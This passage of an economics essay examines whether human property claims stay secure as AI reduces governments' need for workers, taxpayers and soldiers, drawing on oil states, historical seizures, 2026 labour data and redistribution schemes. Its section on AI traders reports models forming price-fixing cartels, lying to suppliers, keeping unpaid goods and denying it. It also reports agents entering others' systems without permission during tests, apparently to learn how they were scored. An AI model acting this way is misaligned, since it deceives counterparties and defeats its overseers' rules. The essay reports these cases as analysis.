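If oil makes rulers less dependent on their people, losing it should make them more dependent again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) compared democracy scores before and after peak oil production in 36 countries where production then declined for at least ten years. The comparison allowed for the general trend among oil producers.

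Democracy scores had followed the general trend before the peak, but began to rise almost immediately after it. Ten years later, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend, and by 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of national income over the first ten years. Protests became more common and elections more competitive, and governments did not respond with more violence.

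This is probably the best evidence that a ruler's source of income affects how much power people have. The year oil production peaks is hard to predict, so governments are unlikely to have started reforming in anticipation. But a war or a change of policy around the time of the peak could still have affected both oil and politics. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil, so needing people's taxes again did not quickly reverse the earlier damage.

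In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviews the wider research and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies, and it suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter. It is not direct evidence about property, since people can lose political influence and still keep their homes.

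### Norway and Kuwait

Norway and Kuwait both became rich from oil, but Norway was already a democracy when it found large fields in 1969. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's national income and 46% of Kuwait's, according to Ross's figures. Norway also continued to tax wages and spending heavily, so its government still depended on its workers. Its case is good evidence that institutions can survive a windfall, but it doesn't show whether they can survive without human labour.

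Kuwait comes closer to being a state that does not need its citizens' work. Its government gets most of its income from oil, and most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, which could manage without many of them. Even so, the government has generally let citizens keep their homes and businesses, and has given them subsidies, housing support and jobs. Kuwaitis have much less political power than Norwegians. The emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024, and this did not lead to a general seizure of property. Property can therefore stay secure, at least for a time, even when citizens have little political voice.

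Foreigners make up about two thirds of Kuwait's population and do most of the work in private firms, but with narrow exceptions they may not own land. Property rights follow citizenship, which workers cannot obtain just by being useful. This suggests that being needed is not the main thing that secures property rights. A company can send home a worker who causes trouble and hire another, so the economy depends on foreign workers as a group but not much on any one of them.

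People in the oil monarchies of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia can own a great deal for decades, but they can do little to protect it if the ruler turns against them. Since 2024 the Kuwaiti government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, who can lose state benefits and the right to own land as a result. Saudi Arabia detained hundreds of princes and businessmen in 2017 and said it had recovered over $100 billion from them in settlements. The government called this a campaign against corruption, but those who paid had no independent court to decide whether they owed the money.

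A future like Kuwait's would still be much better than starvation. AI could produce so much that a ruler would not need ordinary people's houses and might prefer to keep people content. But keeping all of humanity comfortable would be harder than keeping Kuwaitis comfortable, because Kuwait is rich, has only about one and a half million citizens, and sells oil to countries where people work.

### Secure property without elections

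Singapore and China show that investors can feel safe where voters have little chance of changing the government. The same party has governed Singapore since before independence in 1965. Foreign companies have built factories and offices there with little fear of losing them, partly because courts reliably enforce commercial contracts. Singapore has almost no natural resources, so its government has depended heavily on investors and skilled workers who could go elsewhere.

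Singapore's government has been less generous to people who owned land that it wanted. A 1966 law gave it wide powers to buy land for public purposes. From 1973 to 2007, the law limited compensation to the land's value on a fixed earlier date, which the government updated only occasionally. If a plot was worth 100 on that date and 300 when the state took it, the owner received 100. The state used much of the land for housing, and most Singaporeans now live in flats they bought from it on 99-year leases. Many people probably gained more from the housing than they would have from secure land ownership, but the law deprived landowners of money they would have received in a free sale.

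China's government has allowed private business since its economic reforms began in 1978, and since 2004 the constitution has included a promise to protect lawful private property. Assadi uses China to argue that even nominally socialist economies need secure property to function. Local officials have good reasons to protect factories, which bring jobs, taxes and promotions, but they have had less reason to protect farmers on the edges of cities. For decades they paid farmers for their land according to what it had produced, then sold the right to build on it for much more.

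Both countries therefore fit the argument that governments protect the owners they need. They also show that property can be secure for some purposes and not others, and that rising wealth does not prevent a government from underpaying owners whose land is worth more to someone else. They don't show that property would be secure under a government that needed nobody, because both have relied on workers and investors throughout.

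### Seizure from people whose work was needed

Being useful to rulers has often failed to protect people. The Bolsheviks depended on Russian peasants for food and on workers for weapons, yet this did not prevent the confiscations of War Communism from 1918 to 1921. Lenin and his colleagues did not intend to ruin the economy. According to Assadi, Lenin predicted in 1918 that socialism would make Russia the greatest state in the world within half a year.

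On the usual estimates, Russian industry produced less than a third as much in 1921 as in 1913, and large factories produced only about a fifth. Coal output fell from 29 million tonnes to 9 million, and steel from 4.3 million to 0.2 million. Civil war and foreign blockade caused part of this collapse, but people also had very little incentive to produce more. Suppose a family needs 10 sacks of grain and could grow 15. If officials take everything above 10, the family gains nothing from growing the last five. If they take only 3, the family can keep 12 by growing all 15.

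Lenin switched to a fixed tax of this kind in March 1921, amid peasant revolts and a naval mutiny, and let peasants sell what was left. His retreat supports the idea that a ruler's need for people eventually restrains him. But less than a decade later Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms, and millions starved in 1932 and 1933. The Soviet state still needed the peasants' grain but had become better at taking it, and it kept the collective farms for another six decades.

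Plantation owners in the American South depended almost entirely on enslaved workers, so they used force to stop them from leaving. If people cannot withhold their work, being needed may give their rulers a reason to control them more tightly. Losing economic importance would therefore not make every group less free. But most people who earn wages today can quit, strike and move, and they would lose whatever leverage these choices give them if their work were no longer needed.

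### When settlers wanted land but not labour

In the cases above, rulers still wanted people to produce something. American settlers mostly wanted Native Americans' land, so they had less reason to care whether its owners stayed. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that settlers sometimes bought land by treaty and sometimes took it by force because both sides compared what they would lose by fighting with what they would give up in a deal. For much of the early period, Native nations were strong enough that settlers found it better to negotiate.

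Anderson and McChesney attributed part of the later change to the growth of the standing army. Local settlers who raised a militia risked their own lives and money, but a national army spread the cost over taxpayers who lived far away. Suppose a group of settlers values a piece of land at 100 and could buy it for 40 or take it in a war that costs 60. If they have to fight the war themselves, they will buy the land. If the army bears 50 of the cost, fighting costs them only 10, so they will press for war, even though it is still wasteful for the country as a whole.

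Thompson lists the article among works showing that cooperation can survive without a state. It did survive during the years of trade, but the article also shows how quickly cooperation can end when force becomes less risky for those who want to use it. Robot soldiers could have the same effect as the standing army, because people could order a seizure without risking their own lives.

Becoming more productive did not protect the Cherokees from losing their land. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which he thought would leave them needing less land, and Assadi says that this worked well for many tribes, including the Cherokees. But under Andrew Jackson, the government took land that it had recognised as theirs by treaty. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on the ruling, and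 in 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokees west.

Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the government's point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and later wars became more expensive. He blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He may be right about the cost, but the settlers who received the land did not pay most of it. The Cherokees had treaties, productive farms and a favourable court decision, and still lost their land because nobody strong enough to enforce their claim was willing to do so.

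Conquerors did not always go this far. Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some Indian royal families kept their lands until 1948. But the British had relatively few people in India and relied on Indian soldiers, officials and taxpayers to govern it. So the Indian case is better evidence that a stronger party spares people it needs than that it spares people in general.

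### Owners who do not work

Retired people and children are the most familiar examples of owners whose work nobody needs. In rich countries their property is usually about as secure as anyone else's. A five-year-old who inherits a house can't vote, strike or fight for it, but a trustee looks after it for her and a judge can punish the trustee for stealing. On its face, this is strong evidence that people don't have to be productive to keep what they own.

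But these owners have close ties to people who do work. A retired cleaner may have a daughter who pays taxes and a nephew in the police. Workers also expect to retire and want their children to inherit, so they have selfish reasons to support the same rules. We would learn more from owners who lived off their property without such ties to the people in charge.

English monasteries had lived on rents from large estates for centuries. When Henry VIII broke with the Pope in the 1530s, he no longer valued the monks' prayers and saw the monks as possible opponents. He closed the monasteries and took their land, though most of the monks received pensions. Parliament, which represented landowners, passed the laws that allowed this, and many landowners later bought monastic estates from the crown. The landowners in Parliament apparently cared more about what they could gain than about the precedent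 for seizing property.

The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, owned the rights to the oil under their land, and by the early 1920s it had made them some of the richest people in the world. Local courts declared many Osage adults incompetent and appointed guardians, usually white businessmen or lawyers, to control their money. Guardians stole millions of dollars. Other people murdered Osage to inherit their shares of the oil income, sometimes after marrying into their families. The killers murdered at least two dozen people.

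The Osage had valid legal title the whole time, and the oil companies kept paying them. They lost much of their money because outsiders controlled the courts and could profit from abusing that power. Federal investigations eventually led to the conviction of some of the murderers, and Congress changed the inheritance rules in 1925. White landowners nearby had little reason to fear similar treatment, which again suggests that people can rob one group of owners without making all the others feel unsafe.

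Both examples suggest that people who live off property are safest when those who enforce the law see them as part of their own group. Neither proves that owners need working relatives, since the monks also had political enemies and the Osage also faced intense racism. Under full automation, parents would still love their children, but working relatives would no longer provide taxes and labour, so the retired cleaner's daughter would need someone to protect her property too.

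### Why no past ruler is a full test

Every ruler in these cases needed people to carry out orders. In October 1307 Philip IV had officers across France arrest the Templars on a single day. The arrests would have failed if enough officers had refused or had warned the Templars. Oil-rich rulers also need soldiers and police, and Andersen and colleagues note that such governments spend heavily to buy the loyalty of their armed forces.

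A ruler's need for enforcers can protect many people who are not enforcers themselves. Suppose he depends on 50,000 soldiers, police and officials, and each has ten close relatives whose property they would defend. If their families do not overlap, he has to leave the property of 550,000 people alone. In a country with as many citizens as Kuwait, that is more than a third of them. If machines let him rule with 500 enforcers, he would have to spare only 5,500 people.

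We have no record of what rulers do when they need no human labour at all. Even the most oil-dependent countries in Ross's data exported fuel worth less than half of their national income, and people still staffed their armies and courts. In Ross's model, each additional barrel did less harm to democracy the more a country already depended on oil. If that pattern continued, the last steps towards full automation might do less harm than the first. But it might not continue once a ruler could replace the army with machines, because no country Ross studied could do that.

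The argument that machines could enforce the law better than people has the same gap in its evidence. The Cherokees lost their land although the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour, and the Osage lost money to guardians the courts had appointed. Officials who could not be bribed, frightened or told to ignore a ruling might have protected both peoples. No past government has had such officials, so we cannot know from history whether a ruler would let them keep working that way once they ruled against him.

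## How far AI has taken over economic and institutional roles

No past ruler could govern without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Counting can partly show how close today's governments and firms have come to managing without them. Statisticians count jobs every month, but few people count automated court decisions or the soldiers that drones might replace.

### Work

American employment in late 2026 does not look like the start of mass displacement. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Employers had added about 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025. The government also cut its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs. If the 86,000 average doesn't yet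 include that cut, the corrected average would still be about 78,000 a month.

Factories added 101,000 jobs in 2026 and construction firms added 95,000, after both cut jobs in 2025. AI has created some of these jobs. In October, spending on data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double the rate a year earlier. The jobs AI has created may not last, because building a data centre takes far more people than running one.

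A low unemployment rate can hide people who have stopped looking for work. The American labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in a year, and IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) notes that the official figures don't show why. Economists mention retirement and tighter immigration as possible causes. Even if AI had displaced all of those people and they were still looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would be only about 4.6%. The number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, whereas we would expect it to rise if AI were making people give up looking.

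Displacement might show up first in particular industries. Employment in finance has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, though lenders also cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Employment in information and professional services, where AI can help with much of the work, hardly changed in November.

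The strongest evidence of displacement concerns young people. In an August 2026 update of a Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Firms could produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anybody. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is consistent with the national figures.

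More firms are using AI, but most still don't report doing so. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. The measure counts firms rather than tasks, so a bakery that uses AI to write a menu counts as much as a bank that uses it to assess loans. McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

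### The tax base

Governments still depend heavily on taxing people who work. OECD countries, most of which are rich, get on average about half of their tax revenue from labour and another 30% from consumption, according to an *Economist* article that Mint republished. The United States has no national consumption tax and relies on labour even more.

If half of a government's revenue comes from labour, a one-fifth fall in taxable wages would cut that revenue by about a tenth at unchanged rates, before any extra tax from higher profits. No fall like that has happened yet. *The Economist* notes that workers have received roughly two thirds of income throughout modern history, and that this ratio has mostly held, although America's labour share has fallen on some measures. A selfish government would therefore still lose a lot of money by driving its workers away.

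### Management and research

The fastest reported change is within AI companies, and the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of it Claude had led.

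OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Outside studies suggest that AI can write most of the code without doing most of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both sets of results.

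AI also manages a few small businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run things, has opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that when a café run by the company's agents needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's two workers and guarantees their pay. The company says that "for now" nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgment alone.

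A manager's right to overrule an AI is less useful if she has no time to check what it does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. Suppose a manager can check 50 decisions a day. If an agent makes 100, she can check half of them. If it makes 5,000, she has the same legal powers but can check only 1%, so a harmful decision chosen at random has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

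Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy such agents anyway, because the firm keeps the gain while other people bear some of the risk. Using a second AI to check the first might not help much, since both could miss the same errors. They also worry that fewer people will be able to check AI's work, because experts learn by doing routine tasks when they are young. If AI explains the employment gap that the Stanford researchers found, this may already be happening. But Catalini and colleagues offer a theory, and nobody seems to have measured a decline in the supply of experts.

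### Investment, payments and public decisions

Investors have delegated some decisions to AI but can still take them back. Funds that use AI models to pick shares have existed since at least 2017, and they remain small. A registered adviser with human staff is responsible for what each fund buys, and investors who dislike the results can sell their stake.

Shareholder voting may be changing faster. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset managers would stop using proxy advisers (firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings) and rely on the bank's own AI platform for American votes. The platform gives recommendations to portfolio managers, who can ignore them. But if several large investors came to trust similar models, the same mistake about when to let a company issue new shares could lead them to approve issues that dilute shareholders at many companies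 at once.

Companies are building ways for people to authorise software to spend their money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses digitally signed "mandates" to authorise payments that an AI agent starts. The customer can refuse to sign, but a payment that has already gone through may be hard to recover.

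Tax offices have automated more than most other parts of government. France has used AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools, with officials checking the results before sending bills. German law has allowed fully automatic tax assessments since 2017. Taxpayers who disagree can file an objection, which an official then reviews, and can go to court after that.

A right of appeal can take a long time to work. From 2015 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, based on a crude averaging of their yearly income. The software used simple arithmetic rather than AI. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. People could have overruled the system at any time, but many recipients paid money they did not owe before anyone overruled it.

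Judges and arbitrators still sign the decisions that AI helps to write. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper, and a human arbitrator must approve each award. Earlier that year two American federal judges withdrew faulty rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Both judges could have rejected the drafts, but they acted only after others pointed out the errors.

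### Police and armed forces

Governments do not publish how many of their soldiers they could manage without. The United States still has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. Its policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. In Ukraine, people still steer most attack drones, although some drones can follow a target by themselves in the last moments before impact.

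Police forces have automated surveillance more than arrests. Facial recognition cameras can pick a suspect out of a crowd, but officers have to detain him. Evictions also still require bailiffs.

Soldiers could lose the protection they get from being able to refuse orders even if figures for the size of the army do not change. If a government keeps 50,000 soldiers but buys enough drones for 5,000 troops to put down a revolt, the other 45,000 lose most of that protection. Automating surveillance could have a similar effect, since a few loyal officers could do more if they knew exactly whom to arrest.

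### What AI agents do when they trade

Experiments with AI traders give some idea of how markets would work if AI did the buying and selling. In an early experiment in December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let one AI agent run a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and failed after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*.

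Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. A customer might want enchiladas that usually cost $10, from a restaurant with live music. The simulation values meeting the whole request at twice the usual price, or $20, so she gains $11 if her agent gets both for $9. If her agent buys enchiladas for $7 from a restaurant without music, the order counts as worthless and she loses $7.

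When the agents chose from the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. When they had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than someone who always bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. But customers' total gains fell when the agents had 100 search results instead of three, by 4% for the least affected model and 65% for the most affected.

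The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant with better food but a slower program would have lost most of its customers. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. Still, the result shows that a market can clear while rewarding something no client wants, even when every agent is trying to help its client.

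Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests how AI agents behave when the aim is profit. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is the money it holds after a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later version joined fewer cartels and behaved more honestly, but earned less.

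In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a simulated vending business. The models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

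Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers newer models, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those lower prices.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the September Arena | What Andon Labs observed |
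|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not compete | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not compete | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Rejected cartels about thirty times, but lied to suppliers |

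Keeping goods without paying for them is a small violation of property rights. It happened where nobody would punish it, which is when Thompson's model predicts that a selfish AI will steal. But the AI model that earned the most never lied, so success did not require dishonesty. The behaviour also changed between versions. Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 colluded in none. This suggests that an AI's respect for rules depends a good deal on how its maker trained it, and that a company could improve or worsen it within months.

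The results of the vending machine simulation may not carry over to real markets. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* notes that the models knew they were in a simulation and that nobody effectively enforced the rules. People who deceive others in a game don't usually do so outside it, but it is less clear that AI models make the same distinction. The simulation also includes dishonest suppliers, which might make some deception look like ordinary bargaining.

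In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests, as both companies acknowledged. This shows that agents pursuing a goal may ignore an owner's right to exclude them, and that prohibitions don't reliably stop them. It doesn't show that the agents were trying to own anything or rejected property in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought the agents in the largest case were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

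### Which dependences have weakened

| What institutions need people for | Best current figure | Who measured it | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 4% unemployment; 19% employment gap for young people in exposed jobs | US Bureau of Labor Statistics; Stanford researchers | Small overall, possibly large for beginners |
| Taxes | About half of revenue comes from labour | *The Economist*, for OECD members | No clear fall |
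| Management and research | AI "leads" 26% of research at one company | Anthropic, about itself | Large in AI companies, uncertain elsewhere |
| Investment and shareholder voting | No total found | Individual firms, about themselves | Unknown |
| Administration and courts | No total found | Nobody, apparently | Some automation, with people able to overrule it |
| Police and armed forces | No measure of how many people machines could replace | Nobody, apparently | Unknown |

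In late 2026, governments therefore still need most of the people whose property they protect. Even a selfish government would have good reason to protect homes and savings, so their present security is weak evidence against the worry about AI. The Stanford finding is worth watching, but a government that loses some tax from 23-year-old programmers still depends on everyone else.

The best figures cover work and taxes, but history suggests that control over enforcers may matter more. A government could come to depend much less on soldiers and clerks before unemployment rose at all. It would help to know how many people it takes to carry out an eviction or put down a riot, and how that number is changing. Courts and tax offices could publish how many decisions they automate, how often people appeal them, and how often an official changes the result. If officials almost never changed a result,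 either the software would be very good or nobody would really be checking it, and only an independent review of a random sample could show which.

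## Whether shared ownership and taxes would secure human claims

As long as governments still need workers, workers can press them for an income that does not depend on wages. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals for providing such an income. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and other assets and uses the income for its citizens. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves.

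All three schemes could pay citizens the same amount. Suppose machines earn 100 units a year. Citizens receive 50 if the state taxes that income at 50% and shares out the money, or if they own half of the machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey by the economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. The schemes differ mainly in who could interrupt the payments.

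### From the company to the citizen

| Scheme | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who pays the citizen | Who could stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes | Private investors | Private investors | A government agency | The legislature, the tax office, or investors who move their capital abroad |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers | The fund or the treasury | The legislature, the managers, or a foreign government where the fund invests |
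| Universal basic capital | Citizens, usually through a broker | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | The companies, through the broker | Company directors, the broker, or a legislature that changes the law |

A basic income gives people no claim to any particular asset. They rely on voting for politicians, who can tax companies that do business in the country. A wealth fund adds some control because the state can also vote at company meetings, and it receives dividends wherever the company moves. Under universal basic capital, people own the assets themselves, so the income from them doesn't have to pass through the treasury.

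Citizens who own shares still depend on company directors, who could reinvest all profits and pay no dividends. If 50 million people together held a tenth of a company, they could not outvote a founder who controlled the rest. Trammell and Ho suggest that the law could let small shareholders veto certain changes, and point out that a democratically run fund that voted all its shares together might give people more influence than millions of separate accounts.

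Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again, as it did in Russia after the Soviet collapse. But property rights usually include the right to sell. Banning sales protects shareholders from bad bargains but also prevents them from selling when they expect the government to take their shares.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, proposes that governments cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to pay before building anything. But a small group of investors would still own the machines.

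### What a stake in AI would pay

A simple example shows how large a fund would have to be. Suppose that:

- the country's output is $60,000 a year per person;
- AI companies' profits equal 20% of that output;
- the government taxes those profits at 25%;
- the companies pay out 60% of what is left and reinvest the rest;
- the fund owns 10% of every AI company and passes on all its dividends equally.

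Each person then receives

60,000 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.10 = $540 a year.

No large economy has AI profits near 20% of output today. The same stake would pay much less now and much more after full automation:

| Output per person | AI profits as a share of output | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 2% | $54 |
| $60,000 | 20% | $540 |
| $120,000 | 40% | $2,160 |
| $600,000 | 60% | $16,200 |

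A fund of this size would therefore not replace wages in the early years, when people might first lose their jobs. Even if the fund owned every AI company outright, it would pay only $5,400 in the second row. In the last row, a one-tenth stake is enough for a modest living if land and energy have not become much more expensive.

The *Economist* column that Mint republished argues that owning shares is similar in principle to taxing profits. In the second row, raising the tax rate from 25% to 29.5% would yield $540 per person, the same amount the fund pays out. The fund would also own a tenth of the profits that companies reinvest, worth another $360 per person each year. But the government would have to acquire the shares, which would cost $18,000 per person at 20 times yearly profits after tax.

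Buying shares early would be cheaper for the government only if investors had not already raised prices in expectation of future profits. The government would also have to guess which companies would succeed, a problem that taxation avoids. It could reduce this risk by buying a little of every listed company, as index funds do, but it would then miss private companies.

### Replacing the taxes on work

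Governments would have to replace the revenue they now collect from workers before funding anything new. In the average OECD country in 2023, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of tax revenue and social security contributions 25.5%, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The total, about 49%, is close to the usual estimate that half of revenue comes from labour.

That estimate may be slightly too high, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rent and pensions. In a separate chapter, OECD (2025) found that employees' earnings were the largest source of income tax in all 29 countries studied, but supplied less than 60% of it in five. If earnings supplied three quarters of income tax on average, labour's share of all tax revenue would be about 43%. In the EU, labour's share was 51.5% in 2024, up from 51.1% a year earlier, according to European Commission figures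 reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth* (2026).

Governments are still becoming more dependent on taxing work. Taxes and contributions took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the most since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). An economist quoted there says labour is "easy" to tax compared with capital, which can move abroad.

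Income tax and social contributions raise about 17% of GDP in the average OECD country, while corporation tax raises less than 4%. To replace the other two, corporation tax would have to raise more than five times as much as it does now. Its rate would have to rise far less than that, because automation would turn much of the lost wages into profits.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* estimates that EU countries tax labour income at 37.0% and capital income at 19.6%, and that labour receives about 52% of output. At those rates, the two taxes raise 28.6% of output. If labour's share fell to 5%, they would raise only 20.5%. Restoring the lost revenue would require taxing capital income at about 28%. Adding a universal basic income that cost 20% of output would raise that rate to about 49%, which is high but not absurd, since many professionals already pay a similar rate on part of their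 earnings. This assumes that capital does not leave and that its owners do not hide it.

The paper's own model covers a much smaller change, in which machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by about 12%. If public services expand as people demand more of them, the budget deficit rises by 0.87% of output, almost entirely because income shifts from wages to lightly taxed capital. If governments instead provide the same services as before, the deficit falls by 1.54% of output. They could afford 7.3% more services without a larger deficit, but people would want 11.3% more. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they assume that everyone who loses a task to machines finds other work.

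Foreign ownership makes the problem worse. If foreign investors owned all the added machines and countries taxed only their own residents' capital income, the deficit would rise by about 2.9% of output. Taxing the income where the machines operate would reduce the increase to 0.8% if services followed demand. One of the better arguments for a wealth fund is that a country without large AI companies could also use it to buy shares in foreign ones and receive some of their profits.

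### Which taxes would keep working

Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income after full automation to go to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital, because software can be copied freely while hardware remains scarce. A tax on AI software or on tokens would then raise less and less revenue relative to output. If they are right, token taxes could help during the transition but could not support people permanently.

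Capital taxes would reach the income that mattered if countries coordinated them. Consumption taxes discourage investment less, but they would fail if AI systems used most of the output for their own purposes, since a robot factory that builds more robot factories sells nothing to human consumers. The survey concludes that governments would then have to tax capital directly.

Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so a tax that took that entire share would replace less than a third of what OECD governments now collect through income tax and social contributions. If rents rose, land taxes would raise more revenue but would also be harder on homeowners with little income.

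### Whether anyone would keep paying

Somebody must enforce each of these schemes after the people it supports have lost their economic leverage. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that a basic income depends on a fragile equilibrium, in which the state keeps supporting people whose work is worth little and companies keep obeying the state. They note that industrial work helped people win political rights, because literate workers living close together in cities could organise strikes more easily.

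They think this worry may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support disabled, destitute and elderly people whose work employers do not value highly. Rich taxpayers also help enforce the system against one another, because their taxes fund the courts that punish anyone who cheats. This could continue indefinitely. But the people who receive this support, like retired owners, have ties to workers that would count for less after full automation.

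Trammell and Ho make a similar point by imagining a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners give money to everyone else because any owner who refused would lose the other owners' cooperation. This is possible, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A basic income is safer than charity only to the extent that the recipients or their allies can make the owners pay.

The owners could also reduce the payments as a share of output without abolishing them. Growiec and colleagues warn that capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than output. Suppose it starts at 20% of output and grows by 2% a year after inflation, while output grows by 10%. After 20 years, recipients can buy about 49% more than at the start, but their share of output has fallen to 4.4%. They might not protest much until they had to bid against the owners for land.

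Something like this could happen by default. In the EU model, cash benefits make up 17.6% of output. If they kept up with prices but not with growth, their share would fall by about 2 percentage points, more than enough to cancel the 0.87-point rise in the deficit. A finance minister could therefore balance the budget by letting pensioners fall behind. Basic capital avoids this danger because its value rises with that of the companies.

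Growiec and colleagues leave AI takeover out of their comparison, but they consider a milder case in which AI systems respect human property while keeping and reinvesting their own earnings. Inequality among people might then fall even as humanity's share of output approached zero, so a government could share human wealth very equally and still have little to distribute. If AI systems owned 90% of the industry in the last row of the table, and the fund owned a tenth of the remainder, the yearly payment would be $1,620 instead of $16,200.

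### The case for acting early

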